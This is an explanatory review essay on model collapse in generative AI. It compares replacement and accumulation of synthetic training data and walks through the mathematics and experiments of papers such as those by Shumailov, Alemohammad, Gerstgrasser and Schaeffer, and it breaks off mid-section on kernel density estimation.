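# Model collapse in practice: does it matter whether synthetic data replaces real data or accumulates alongside it?

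## What it means to train models on other models' output

Model collapse is the degradation of successive generative models that train on the output of earlier ones. A generative model is a program that learns from many examples, such as texts, pictures or even molecules, and then produces new ones. Until a few years ago, people had written or recorded nearly all of those examples. Models now produce a good part of new text and imagery, and some of it ends up in the training data of later models. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about the effects of this loop, and much of the disagreement depends on whether this synthetic data replaces the older data or accumulates alongside it.

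### Fitting a model and sampling from it

Training examples come from an unknown distribution, in which some kinds of example are more common than others. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe the goal as a second distribution, with adjustable parameters, that comes as close as possible to the first. Training adjusts the parameters, and sampling then draws new examples from the fitted distribution. A bell curve is about the simplest case. If you compute the mean and spread of 1,000 people's heights, then draw 1,000 new heights from the bell curve with that mean and spread, the new heights are a synthetic dataset. Much of the mathematics of model collapse concerns models barely larger than this, because mathematicians can solve them exactly.

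A language model does the same for text. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every sequence of tokens a probability. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, writes that probability as a chain:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_L) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given all the tokens before it. Training raises the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next in the training text. To generate text, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. Whoever runs the model can also set its "temperature" below 1, which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. The resulting text is more predictable and less varied, so some rare content is already missing before anyone trains on it.

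A model fitted to data never matches the source of that data exactly. The average height of a thousand people only approximates the average of the population they were sampled from, and a neural network will miss some patterns and learn others that aren't real. A model trained on another model's samples picks up those errors and adds its own.

Most of what a language model learns comes from pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, which uses text gathered largely by automated crawls of the web. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses far smaller, more specialised datasets. In some experiments on collapse, researchers pretrain a new model from scratch in every round, while in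 others they only fine-tune an existing one, which takes less computation. The results aren't interchangeable, because a fine-tuned model retains much of what it learned in pretraining.

### Two ways back into the training set

Model output can enter the next training set by accident, because crawlers collect pages regardless of origin and synthetic text and images often carry no label. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, found pictures from four earlier generators in LAION-5B, a web collection used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The usual term for this is contamination, meaning that a corpus its users take to be real contains unlabelled synthetic data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite an estimate from February 2024 that ChatGPT alone produced a thousandth of the words humanity produces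 each day. That estimate is nearly three years old and surely too low by now.

Developers also generate training data deliberately, because real data is running short or is costly or private. Alemohammad and colleagues mention medical images, where a synthetic scan can stand in for a patient's. Another example is TinyStories, a dataset of 470 million tokens of short stories at a kindergarten reading level, all generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used it as the starting data for their language experiments, so "real data" in this literature means data from the original source, even if that source is a model. In practice, people wrote or recorded most of it.

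Developers who deliberately train on synthetic data can curate it, which means choosing, filtering, correcting or rewriting data before training. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), for instance, corrects synthetic images and human motions before the next model trains on them. Developers can also use a verifier, which is anything that checks synthetic examples and rejects bad ones, such as a person, a program, a proof checker or another model.

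### Four regimes

In a simple example, the first model trains on 1,000 real documents and then writes 1,000 of its own. Every later model also writes 1,000 documents. One cycle of training and sampling is a round (papers usually say "generation" or "iteration"). The regimes differ in what each later model trains on.

Under **replacement**, each model trains only on the 1,000 documents from the model just before it. The real documents are gone by round 2.

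Under **accumulation**, each model trains on all the real and synthetic data so far. The real share in round *n* is 1/*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows, although all 1,000 real documents remain in the training set.

**Fixed-budget accumulation** keeps the same growing pool, but each model trains on a random 1,000 documents from it. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) introduced this regime in *Collapse or Thrive?*, calling it "accumulate-subsample", because computing budgets may not grow as fast as the supply of synthetic data. On average, the share of real documents in each model's training data falls exactly as it does under accumulation, but here the number of real documents falls too.

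**Accumulation with fresh real data** adds new real documents to the pool after the first round. If 500 arrive each time alongside the 1,000 synthetic ones, the real share gradually falls towards one third, the proportion of real documents in each new batch. Kazdan and colleagues regard this kind of continuing inflow as the most realistic picture of the internet.

The table gives the number and share of real documents among those that each model trains on.

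| Regime | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | 0 of 1,000 (0%) | 0 of 1,000 (0%) | 0 of 1,000 (0%) | 0% |
| Accumulation | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1,000 of 3,000 (33%) | 1,000 of 4,000 (25%) | towards 0% |
| Fixed-budget accumulation | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | about 500 of 1,000 (50%) | about 333 of 1,000 (33%) | about 250 of 1,000 (25%) | towards 0% |
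| Accumulation with fresh real data | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | 1,500 of 2,500 (60%) | 2,000 of 4,000 (50%) | 2,500 of 5,500 (45%) | towards 33% |

The names of other schemes can mislead. Alemohammad and colleagues study a "synthetic augmentation loop" that always keeps the original real data. It counts as accumulation only in the experiments that also keep every earlier batch of synthetic data, since the others keep just the latest batch. Their "fresh data loop" draws new real data each round and drops the old. This differs from the scheme in the last row of the table, so results for one don't automatically apply to the other.

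### Measuring the damage

Test loss is a model's average error on real data held out of training. For a language model, the error on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a confident wrong guess raises the loss a lot. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, is the number of tokens the model is in effect choosing among. Lower is better for both, but perplexity makes it easier to judge changes in loss that look small. One small language model that Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained had a test loss of 1.82 in the first round, a perplexity of about 6. By the tenth round of replacement, the loss was 2.91, a perplexity of about 18.

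An average can hide changes in a distribution's rare cases, called its tail. If ten of the 1,000 documents are in a rare dialect, the loss on those ten could double while the overall average rose by about one per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore distinguish the loss over all real data from the loss on tail cases alone.

A scaling law describes how test loss falls regularly as data, model size or computation grows. Developers rely on it to predict how much a bigger training run will improve a model. Even if synthetic data leaves a model no worse than its predecessor, it might still change the scaling law so that each further batch of data lowers the loss less than it used to.

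### Eight definitions of one phrase

Researchers have called all of these things model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions, along with many papers that gave no explicit definition. The definitions fall into three families: the loss on real data gets worse, the distribution changes shape, or additional data loses its value.

They then applied all eight to one toy problem, linear regression. The first model fits a linear function to noisy real data. Its predictions, with new noise added, become the next round's data, and the process repeats. The last two columns of the table show whether the outcome counts as collapse.

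| Family | Collapse means that … | Replacement | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | test loss rises catastrophically (often with no stated threshold) | yes | no |
| Loss | test loss rises at all, compared with training on real data alone | yes | yes |
| Loss | test loss grows without limit over the rounds | yes | no |
| Shape | variety shrinks towards nothing | no | no |
| Shape | whole clusters of real data vanish or blur together | no | no |
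| Shape | the tail disappears | no | no |
| Shape | models produce things the real distribution does not contain | no | no |
| Scaling | the scaling law changes | yes | yes |

Replacement leads to collapse under four of the definitions, and accumulation does under two. Nobody disputes the mathematical result that error under accumulation rises towards an upper limit of about 1.64 times the first model's error, but whether that counts as collapse depends on which definition is used.

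Definitions also shift within a single work. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, whose experiments in *Nature* made the term "model collapse" famous, had defined an early stage, in which models lose the tail, and a late one, in which they confuse distinct clusters of data. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that one of the Shumailov group's proofs concerns something else, a loss that grows without limit. In that proof, a bell curve is refit each round to a fixed number of samples from the previous curve. Its spread shrinks to zero, while its expected distance from the original grows without limit. The distance grows because the mean drifts at random, and the shrinking spread alone would not make it grow.

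Ott shows that in the same process, the distance settles at a finite value with probability one. The average over all possible runs still diverges, because a few increasingly rare runs stray extremely far and drive it up. The bell curve has therefore collapsed if we judge by variety or expected loss, but not if we judge by the loss in a single actual run.

The clearest case of researchers disagreeing because they use different definitions involves one figure. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator, StyleGAN2, on 70,000 photographs of faces. They accumulated data by keeping all the photographs and adding 70,000 generated faces in every round. They measured error as the Fréchet inception distance, which compares real and generated images by the features that an image-recognition network extracts from them. The error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They considered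 this degradation, which keeping the real photographs had only delayed. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reprinted the curve and drew the opposite conclusion. By their definition, models avoid collapse if their error stays bounded, and an error that levels off is bounded.

Both readings can be right, since a quantity can rise in every round and still never pass a ceiling. Alemohammad and colleagues used the term Model Autophagy Disorder (MAD) rather than "model collapse", and defined it as a growing distance from the real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this distance need not grow without limit. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) later named the middle case "mitigated" MADness, in which the models stop getting worse but stay worse than the first one. The curve covers only about six rounds of one image model, which seems weak evidence for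 calling the degradation either inevitable or avoided. Someone who wants to use the sixth model will mostly care whether twice the error is tolerable, which neither definition settles.

The count of eight definitions comes from researchers with a stake in the debate. Schaeffer also co-wrote *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* and *Collapse or Thrive?*, and the paper with the count argues that the popular fear of collapse is overblown. Still, the list is useful even to readers who reject that conclusion, and it includes definitions under which accumulating data, the approach these researchers defend, does lead to collapse. In practice, it helps to specify the damage each time, whether rising loss, shrinking variety, lost tails or stalled scaling.

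Some researchers argue that training on generated data makes models forget the original distribution, beginning with its tail. Others blame the discarding of old data and expect little harm when data accumulates. A third group argues that synthetic data slows progress even when all the old data is kept. A fourth thinks that whether data is replaced or accumulated matters less than how it is selected, because a good verifier can make synthetic data useful. These researchers disagree about how much real data must keep being added, whether real training corpora more closely resemble replacement or accumulation, and what happens to rare cases and minority groups.

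## The view that training on generated data makes models forget

Concern about model collapse goes back to two preprints from 2023. The first was later published in *Nature* as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). They argue that models trained indiscriminately on generated data irreversibly forget the distribution behind the original data, starting with the rare cases in its tail. In the second, from July 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about images, predicting that later models would lose quality or variety without enough fresh real data in every round of training.

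The models in these experiments were small even for their time, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The mathematical results remain more relevant, although most of them concern the case where synthetic data replaces real data.

### Three sources of error

A model learns from a limited sample, which leaves things out. Shumailov and colleagues call this statistical approximation error and consider it the main cause of collapse. The error would disappear with infinitely many samples.

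Limited expressiveness is a separate problem, because some models cannot represent the real distribution. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of fitting one bell curve to data that come from two, where the fit stays poor however much data there is. Similarly, a neural network of finite size may give some probability to things that never occur, or none to things that do. In the bell curve example, this error on its own would arise only in the first round, since later rounds would fit one bell curve to data from another, which it can match exactly.

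Training can also introduce errors even when the model is expressive enough and has unlimited data. The usual training procedure, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the parameters in small steps and tends towards some solutions rather than others. The quantity that training minimises may also be a poor measure of what the developer wants.

These errors can offset or amplify each other. A more expressive model may smooth out the noise in its sample, or it may copy it. If the model overfits, it can assign a lot of probability to regions that contained no real data. The next dataset then includes examples from those regions, and the next model is trained on them as if they were real. Shumailov and colleagues did not measure how much each source of error contributed in their language model, so the ranking is based on the theory.

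### Why rare items disappear first

Sampling error is easiest to study in a model that only counts. Suppose it records how often each kind of document occurs among *n* = 1,000 documents, then generates 1,000 new ones in the same proportions. If we expect *c* documents of some kind in the new set, the chance of getting none is

(1 − c/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᶜ

The chance of vanishing is 37 per cent for a kind expected once, 5 per cent for a kind expected three times and about 1 in 22,000 for a kind expected ten times. The size of the dataset hardly affects this chance. A phrase expected once in a dataset of a trillion tokens is as likely to vanish as a subject expected once in a dataset of 1,000 documents. Once something has vanished it cannot come back, because the next model gives it a probability of zero.

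Over many rounds, the share of each kind rises and falls at random until it reaches zero or 100 per cent. Shumailov and colleagues show that exactly one kind eventually survives, and that each kind's chance of surviving equals its original share. A dialect that makes up one per cent of the documents therefore has a 99 per cent chance of dying out.

Geneticists have studied this process for decades as the Wright-Fisher model of genetic drift. As *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) explains, each generation in that model is a random sample of the previous generation and replaces it entirely. Without mutation or selection, one genetic variant eventually replaces all the others. Words in a vocabulary correspond to the variants.

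How long does an item last? Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to the number of times it occurred in the original data. Their formula for the chance that an item survives *k* rounds is approximately

P(survival) ≈ 1 − exp(−c × gₖ)

where *c* is now the item's count in the real data, g₁ = 1, and each later value follows from gₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₖ). After many rounds, gₖ is close to 2/*k*. The approximation works for items that make up a small part of the data, and it gives these chances of survival:

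| Occurrences in the real data | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 86% | 18% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 86% |

An item that occurred n times has about an even chance of surviving 3n rounds. Suresh and colleagues also tested their bounds on simple language models that predict each word from the few words before it. These models generated a million tokens per round, starting from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The bounds closely matched the number of surviving words, even though the proof covers only models that ignore the preceding words.

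Neural networks do more than count items, so their results may differ from those in this table. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares trained networks with pure drift. Its text-like sequence generators assigned some probability to items they had never encountered, so they collapsed more slowly than drift predicts. This smoothing also preserved spurious items. These results weaken the claim that lost items can never return, but a network that generates plausible rare items has not necessarily recovered the ones that disappeared.

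### Why the spread shrinks

The other standard example is the bell curve. In each round, a statistician computes the mean and variance (the square of the spread) of 100 numbers, then draws 100 new numbers from the bell curve with that mean and variance. The new variance equals the old one multiplied by a random factor:

σ²ₖ₊₁ = σ²ₖ × χ²₉₉ / 99

Here χ²₉₉ is the sum of 99 squared draws from a standard normal distribution. Its average is 99, so the factor averages 1 and the expected variance never changes.

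Most runs still lose variance, because the factors multiply. For example, a rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the original. The logarithm of the factor averages about −0.0101, so after 100 rounds the typical variance is about e^−1.01, or 36 per cent, of what it was. The average stays constant because the variance grows enormously in a few runs.

Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, simulated a close variant of this process 10,000 times, again with 100 samples per round but with a known mean. By round 100, the variance had fallen below 5 per cent of its starting value in about a tenth of the runs. By round 500, it had done so in more than 70 per cent, while the largest variance in any run exceeded 10,000 times the starting value. Xu and colleagues argue that the typical run is a better guide than the average,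 since developers of language models train one sequence of models, not thousands. That seems right only if the typical run resembles what developers do, which cannot be determined from the toy model.

Shumailov and colleagues proved a more general theorem, in which the variance shrinks to zero while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. It holds for original data from any distribution with nonzero variance, in any number of dimensions. Alemohammad and colleagues proved that the variance also shrinks to zero when samples are deliberately drawn closer to the mean in each round.

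The drift of the mean drives the growing distance. With 100 samples, each round moves the mean by a random amount whose expected square is a hundredth of the current variance. Since the expected variance stays constant, the mean's expected squared distance from its starting point reaches the original variance after 100 rounds and keeps growing. In one dimension, the spread's own contribution to the distance tends to twice the original variance, not to zero as Schaeffer and colleagues write. But it stays bounded, so they are right to attribute the growth to the mean.

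Suresh and colleagues put a limit on how long the shrinking can take. With *n* samples per round, the chance that the spread still exceeds some value ε after *k* rounds is at most

(σ₀/ε) × exp(−k/(4n − 1))

For 100 samples, this bound guarantees that the spread has fallen below a tenth of its starting value in at least 95 per cent of runs by about round 2,100. The typical run reaches that point by about round 450, so the bound is loose. Both figures grow in proportion to the sample size, and with a million samples the typical run would need about 4.6 million rounds.

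Larger samples can even prevent the drift. If only the mean is unknown and the data have a variance of 1, Xu and colleagues show that the expected squared error after *T* rounds is

1/n + 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n_{T−1}

where *n* is the number of real samples and the other terms are the sizes of the synthetic datasets. With datasets of constant size, this sum grows forever. If each dataset is twice as large as the last, it never exceeds 2/*n*. Any growth rate of the form t^(1+s), with *s* above zero, is enough to keep it finite. Errors that always point the same way are harder to contain. In one example with such a bias, the datasets had to grow faster than the square of the number of rounds. Replacement therefore does not always cause this kind of collapse, but avoiding it takes ever more synthetic data and computation.

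### The language-model experiment

For their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2. They divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, gave the model each block and had it predict the next 64. They then fine-tuned the next model on these predictions, which formed a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They generated the text with five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step instead of drawing tokens at random. They fine-tuned nine models in succession on generated text, and repeated the whole process five times with different random seeds.

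OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on the articles before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real ones. When no original data was kept for later rounds, Shumailov and colleagues report a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Only a rise of 20 to 28 points, to roughly 54 to 62, fits a first model at 34, although the wording could also mean a rise from 20 to 28. In the published version, they label the chart's perplexity axis from 35 to 60, which also supports the higher figures.

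In another version, they mixed a random 10 per cent of the original data into every round and found only minor degradation. They also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the real data may not be the only reason the degradation was minor. Schaeffer and colleagues describe perplexity in the preprint's charts as rising at first, then falling back to a plateau 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. That looks more like lasting damage than continuing decline. Even a perplexity of 62 is far below the 115 of the model without fine-tuning, so the later models still learned much about the articles from generated text.

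More of the generated text became text that the first model was likely to produce, which suggests shrinking variety. There was also a growing amount of text that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled architectural history, while the model from round 9 produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

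This experiment is limited evidence about large models because it only fine-tuned OPT-125m, a tiny model. Alemohammad and colleagues listed the lack of training from scratch as a limitation. Shumailov and colleagues answer that fine-tuning should keep a model close to its starting point, so any degradation is more notable. They also cite the environmental impact of training from scratch.

The prompts probably also made the experiment milder. Each synthetic block continued a real one, so real text kept influencing the output even in the version that kept no original data for training. Beam search has the opposite effect, because it favours likely text and would remove unusual wording even from a perfect model's output. The mathematics above assumes random sampling, so the experiment is a poor test of it.

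Shumailov and colleagues checked whether repetition, a common fault of generated text, explained the result. When they penalised repeated phrases, perplexity doubled compared with the original. Repetition is therefore unlikely to be the cause, but a model can avoid repeating itself and still favour likely text. A comparison with ordinary random sampling would have been more useful, but the main paper doesn't include one.

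### Three loops with images

Alemohammad and colleagues avoided two of these problems by training every model from scratch and comparing random with biased sampling. They used StyleGAN2 trained on photographs of faces, a diffusion model (which turns random noise into an image step by step) trained on handwritten digits, and bell curves in 100 dimensions. They measured the distance between real and generated images, precision (the share of generated images that resemble real ones), and recall (the share of real images that the generated ones cover).

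| Loop | Data and model | Real data in each later round | Synthetic data in each later round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic | faces, StyleGAN2 | none | 70,000 | distance rises, precision and recall fall |
| Fully synthetic | digits, diffusion model | none | 60,000 | the same; digits illegible by round 10 |
| Synthetic augmentation | faces, StyleGAN2 | the original 70,000 | 70,000 more each round | the same decline, but slower |
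| Synthetic augmentation | digits, diffusion model | the original 60,000 | the latest 60,000 | a weaker version of the decline |
| Fresh data | digits, diffusion model | 2,000 new | the latest 2,000 | distance settles |
| Fresh data | bell curve | 100 new | the latest 900 | distance settles |

The results in the table are for random sampling. When Alemohammad and colleagues biased the sampling towards typical images, precision improved but recall fell faster. The faces still looked good but grew more alike. Developers and users prefer good-looking images, so this loss of variety seems a more likely form of damage than illegible digits. It is also harder to notice, since each image looks fine on its own.

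In the fresh data loop, the quality of the first model stopped mattering after a few rounds. Digit models ended up equally far from the real data whether the first one trained on 2,000 or 3,000 real images. Some synthetic data helped, because it carried information from earlier real data that was no longer in the training set. With biased sampling, however, too much synthetic data made the bell-curve models worse than models trained on the fresh real data alone. The acceptable ratio of synthetic to real data shrank as the amount of real data grew.

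### How many rounds forgetting takes

Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the counting model must end with a single surviving item, but they doubt that anyone will ever observe this. They estimate that the expected number of rounds before it happens is proportional to *n* × *H*, where *n* is the sample size and *H* is the entropy of the original distribution. Entropy measures variety, and for *N* equally common items it equals the natural logarithm of *N*. Using an estimate of a quadrillion tokens of public text, they conclude that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

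Their formula has the right form for two items but fails for many. On average, it takes at most about 2*n* rounds for every item to become a copy of one original item, however varied the original data. This is a standard result in population genetics, and tracing the copies backwards shows why it holds. Every item in the latest dataset is a copy of some item in the one before, and two lines of descent merge when they lead back to the same item. With *j* separate lines left, the next merger takes about 2*n*/(*j*(*j* − 1)) rounds. These waits add up to about 2*n* rounds by the time one line remains.

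The limit for 1,000 distinct documents is therefore about 2,000 rounds, whereas *n* × *H* gives about 6,900. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* that the expected time lies between the order of *n* and the order of *n*². In their simulations it was near the order of *n*, which agrees with the genetic result. The correction barely affects the argument of Schaeffer and colleagues, because two quadrillion rounds are still far more than anyone will ever run.

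Rare items disappear long before total collapse, though. Seddik and colleagues show that the chance of two randomly drawn items being different shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/*n* per round. With *n* = 1,000 documents, it falls by only one per cent in ten rounds, so a developer who tracked only overall variety would see almost nothing wrong, even though 84 per cent of the items that occurred once would have disappeared.

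A language model predicts the next token from the text before it, so the relevant *n* can be the number of times that particular context occurs rather than the size of the whole corpus. Seddik and colleagues note that a corpus with very many contexts has few examples of each, so any one context can collapse quickly. If a phrase occurs 50 times, the counting model would settle on a single continuation within about 100 rounds on average, even in a corpus of a quadrillion tokens. Their model treats every context separately, whereas real networks pool what they learn from similar contexts. Pooling should slow the collapse, but we can't calculate by how much from the theory.

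Biased sampling reduces variance faster than random sampling error does, and using more data does not slow it. Suppose each round multiplies the variance of a bell curve by 0.9 before drawing new samples, as in the biased version that Alemohammad and colleagues analysed. After ten rounds, only about 35 per cent of the variance is left, whether each round uses 100 samples or a trillion. Without the bias, random sampling error takes about 100 rounds to remove as much variance with 100 samples per round. Biased sampling seems to deserve more attention than the distant prospect of total collapse, since low temperatures, beam search and a preference for attractive images all make the output less varied.

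*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) defines forgetting as any change in a model's predictions during training on its own output, and offers what it calls a "tautological explanation" of why degradation is inevitable. This approach may help organise the theory, but it doesn't show how large the change is or how soon it matters.

A more serious difficulty is that the proof assumes each round's generated data replaces the earlier data. In their diagram, Shumailov and colleagues add each round's output to the existing data and train the next model on the combination, which they say is what happens on the internet. Their mathematics uses only the latest model's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Author Correction*, where they fixed a misprint in the stated assumptions. The language experiments in the original paper kept either none of the original articles or a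 tenth of them. The theorem is sound, but it does not apply to the process in the diagram, because that process keeps the old data.

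## The view that collapse comes from discarding old data

Training a model doesn't delete anything from the internet, so developers who collect data for the next model will find most of the old pages still there, along with whatever people and models have published since. A group of researchers, most of them at Stanford, therefore reject the assumption that new training data replaces old data. Schaeffer and colleagues call it "highly unrealistic". Kazdan and colleagues quote a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who pointed out that nobody is going to replace the *Mona Lisa* or *The Lord of the Rings* with generated data.

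*Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse*, a 2024 workshop paper, states this view as two claims. The first is that models collapsed in the early experiments because the experimenters discarded past data and trained mostly or entirely on the latest model's output. The second is that models don't collapse if synthetic data is added to the existing data instead. The first claim could be true without the second, since accumulation might only slow the damage. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore needed to prove that the error stays below some ceiling, and to check whether neural networks behave similarly.

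Their version of accumulation is pessimistic in other respects. No new real data arrives after the first round, and nobody filters the synthetic data.

### The regression result, step by step

Linear regression estimates how a quantity depends on several inputs, for example how the price of a house depends on its floor area, its age and its distance from a station. The true answer is a weighted sum of the *d* inputs plus random noise with variance σ². An analyst with *T* examples chooses the weights that fit them best. These weights come out slightly wrong, because the analyst fits some of the noise along with the pattern:

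ŵ₁ = w* + A·E₁

Here w* stands for the true weights, E₁ for the noise in the *T* real answers, and A for a matrix that depends only on the inputs. If the inputs are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, the expected squared error of the weights is

s = σ² × d / (T − d − 1)

More noise or more inputs increase this error, and more examples reduce it.

The model's predictions for the same inputs, with new noise of the same size, become the next round's data. Under replacement, the next model starts from the first model's error and adds one of its own, so ŵ₂ = ŵ₁ + A·E₂. After *n* rounds, the weights are off by A·(E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ). The noise in each round is independent of the noise in the others, so the expected squared errors add up:

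error under replacement = s × n

Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe had proved this earlier in 2024. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used the same set-up and changed only what happens to the old data.

Under accumulation, the model in round *n* fits *n* batches that share the same inputs. Its weights are therefore the average of the weights that each batch would give on its own. The first n − 1 batches average out at ŵₙ₋₁, the previous model's weights. The new batch would give ŵₙ₋₁ + A·Eₙ, and it counts for 1/n of the total:

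ŵₙ = (n − 1)/n × ŵₙ₋₁ + 1/n × (ŵₙ₋₁ + A·Eₙ) = ŵₙ₋₁ + A·Eₙ/n

The new noise now moves the weights only 1/n as far. Since the error is squared, round *n* adds s/n² to it, and the total is

error under accumulation = s × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < s × π²/6 ≈ 1.645 × s

Leonhard Euler showed in the eighteenth century that this sum approaches π²/6, so the error stays below that ceiling however many rounds follow.

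Suppose the noise variance is 1, and there are 10 inputs and 111 examples per round. Then the first model's error, *s*, is 10/100, or 0.1. The middle row of the table shows a regime that Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe suggested to Gerstgrasser and colleagues as a comparison. In it, each model trains only on its predecessor's output, but the synthetic dataset grows every round to match the size of the accumulated pool.

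| Regime | Error after *n* rounds | Round 4 | Round 10 | Round 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | s × n | 0.40 | 1.00 | 10.0 | none |
| Replacement with growing datasets | s × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.52 | none |
| Accumulation | s × (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n²) | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.1645 |

By round 100, larger datasets alone have removed about 96 per cent of the difference between replacement and accumulation. Without the old data, the error still grows without limit, but it would take about 12,400 rounds to reach 1.0, compared with ten under ordinary replacement. For any number of rounds developers are likely to run, most of the benefit in this example comes from the size of the dataset. However, growing the dataset without keeping old data requires about 51 times as many synthetic examples over 100 rounds as accumulation does.

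By the same algebra, if the analyst discards only the real batch and keeps every synthetic one, the error still has a ceiling, but it rises from 1.645 × s to 2.645 × s. In this model, then, keeping old data of any kind is enough to stop the error from growing without limit.

However, accumulating data never reduces the error. The noise from the first round, E₁, is not reduced in the weights, because every later batch includes it. By round 100 the pool contains 11,100 examples, and a model trained on them is worse than one trained on only the 111 real examples.

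### How far the ceiling generalises

Linear regression is very different from a language model, and some commentators doubted that the result would carry over. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, proved that the same ceiling applies to a large family of statistical models, including logistic regression, which estimates the probability of each category instead of a number. With many examples per round, every fitted model is so close to the truth that its samples look almost like real data. The errors from different rounds then combine as they do in linear regression, whichever model in the family is used.

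Dey and Donoho express the result as efficiency, the share of the real data that would be enough to train an equally accurate model on real data alone. Under accumulation, efficiency never falls below 6/π², or about 61 per cent. If this held for a model trained on 1,000 real documents, its successors would always be at least as accurate as a model trained on about 608 real documents. Under replacement, the efficiency of the *n*th model is 1/*n*, so the hundredth model would be no better than one trained on ten real documents.

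The proof requires the number of examples per round to become very large while the number of rounds stays fixed. It also assumes that the family of models contains the real distribution, which removes one of the sources of error that Shumailov and colleagues identified. Dey and Donoho note that the last layer of a language model is itself a kind of logistic regression, but their proof takes the inputs to that layer as given, whereas a language model has to learn them from the same data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, without some assumptions of this kind, models can collapse arbitrarily quickly even while the original data stays in the training set.

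Dey and Donoho's experiments are less clear-cut than their theorem. They fitted logistic regressions to four small datasets, including records of heart patients and *Titanic* passengers, and the test loss barely rose over 50 rounds of accumulation. They then classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, using features from four pretrained networks. There the loss rose under accumulation too, although more slowly than under replacement. They stopped training early in these runs to save computation, so the fits weren't exact and the theorem doesn't strictly cover them.

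### A bell curve that keeps its spread

The bell curve that loses its spread under replacement keeps nearly all of it under accumulation. Kazdan and colleagues worked out the limit exactly. With *n* now the number of samples per round, the batch in round *k* makes up 1/*k* of the pool, so its sampling error moves the pooled mean only 1/*k* as far as it would on its own. The expected variance shrinks in that round by a factor of

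1 − 1/(n × k²)

Another formula of Euler's gives the product of these factors over infinitely many rounds:

final expected variance = original variance × sin(x)/x, where x = π/√n

For 100 samples per round, x is about 0.314 and sin(x)/x is about 0.984, so the curve loses about 1.6 per cent of its variance in total. One percentage point of that loss occurs in the first round, because this way of computing variance from a sample gives a slight underestimate. The total loss is about 16 per cent with ten samples per round and 0.16 per cent with 1,000.

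The expected squared error of the mean also levels off, at 1.6 per cent of the original variance, which is again about 1.64 times the first-round value. If new data replaces the old, this error grows without limit.

The average also describes a single run better than it did under replacement. With 100 samples per round, the final variance in a single run is typically within about 18 per cent of the average, and most of that scatter comes from the first real sample. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, later extended the result to bell curves in any number of dimensions and to synthetic batches of any size. They prove that the expected loss of variance never exceeds twice its first-round value.

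### Errors that always point the same way

The errors discussed so far are random, so they partly cancel. Kazdan and colleagues also studied kernel density estimation, a method whose errors repeat in the same direction. It places a small bump over every data point and adds the bumps to form a smooth distribution. The analyst chooses the width of the bumps, called the bandwidth. To draw a sample, a program picks a data point and shifts it by a random amount, usually about one bandwidth or less.

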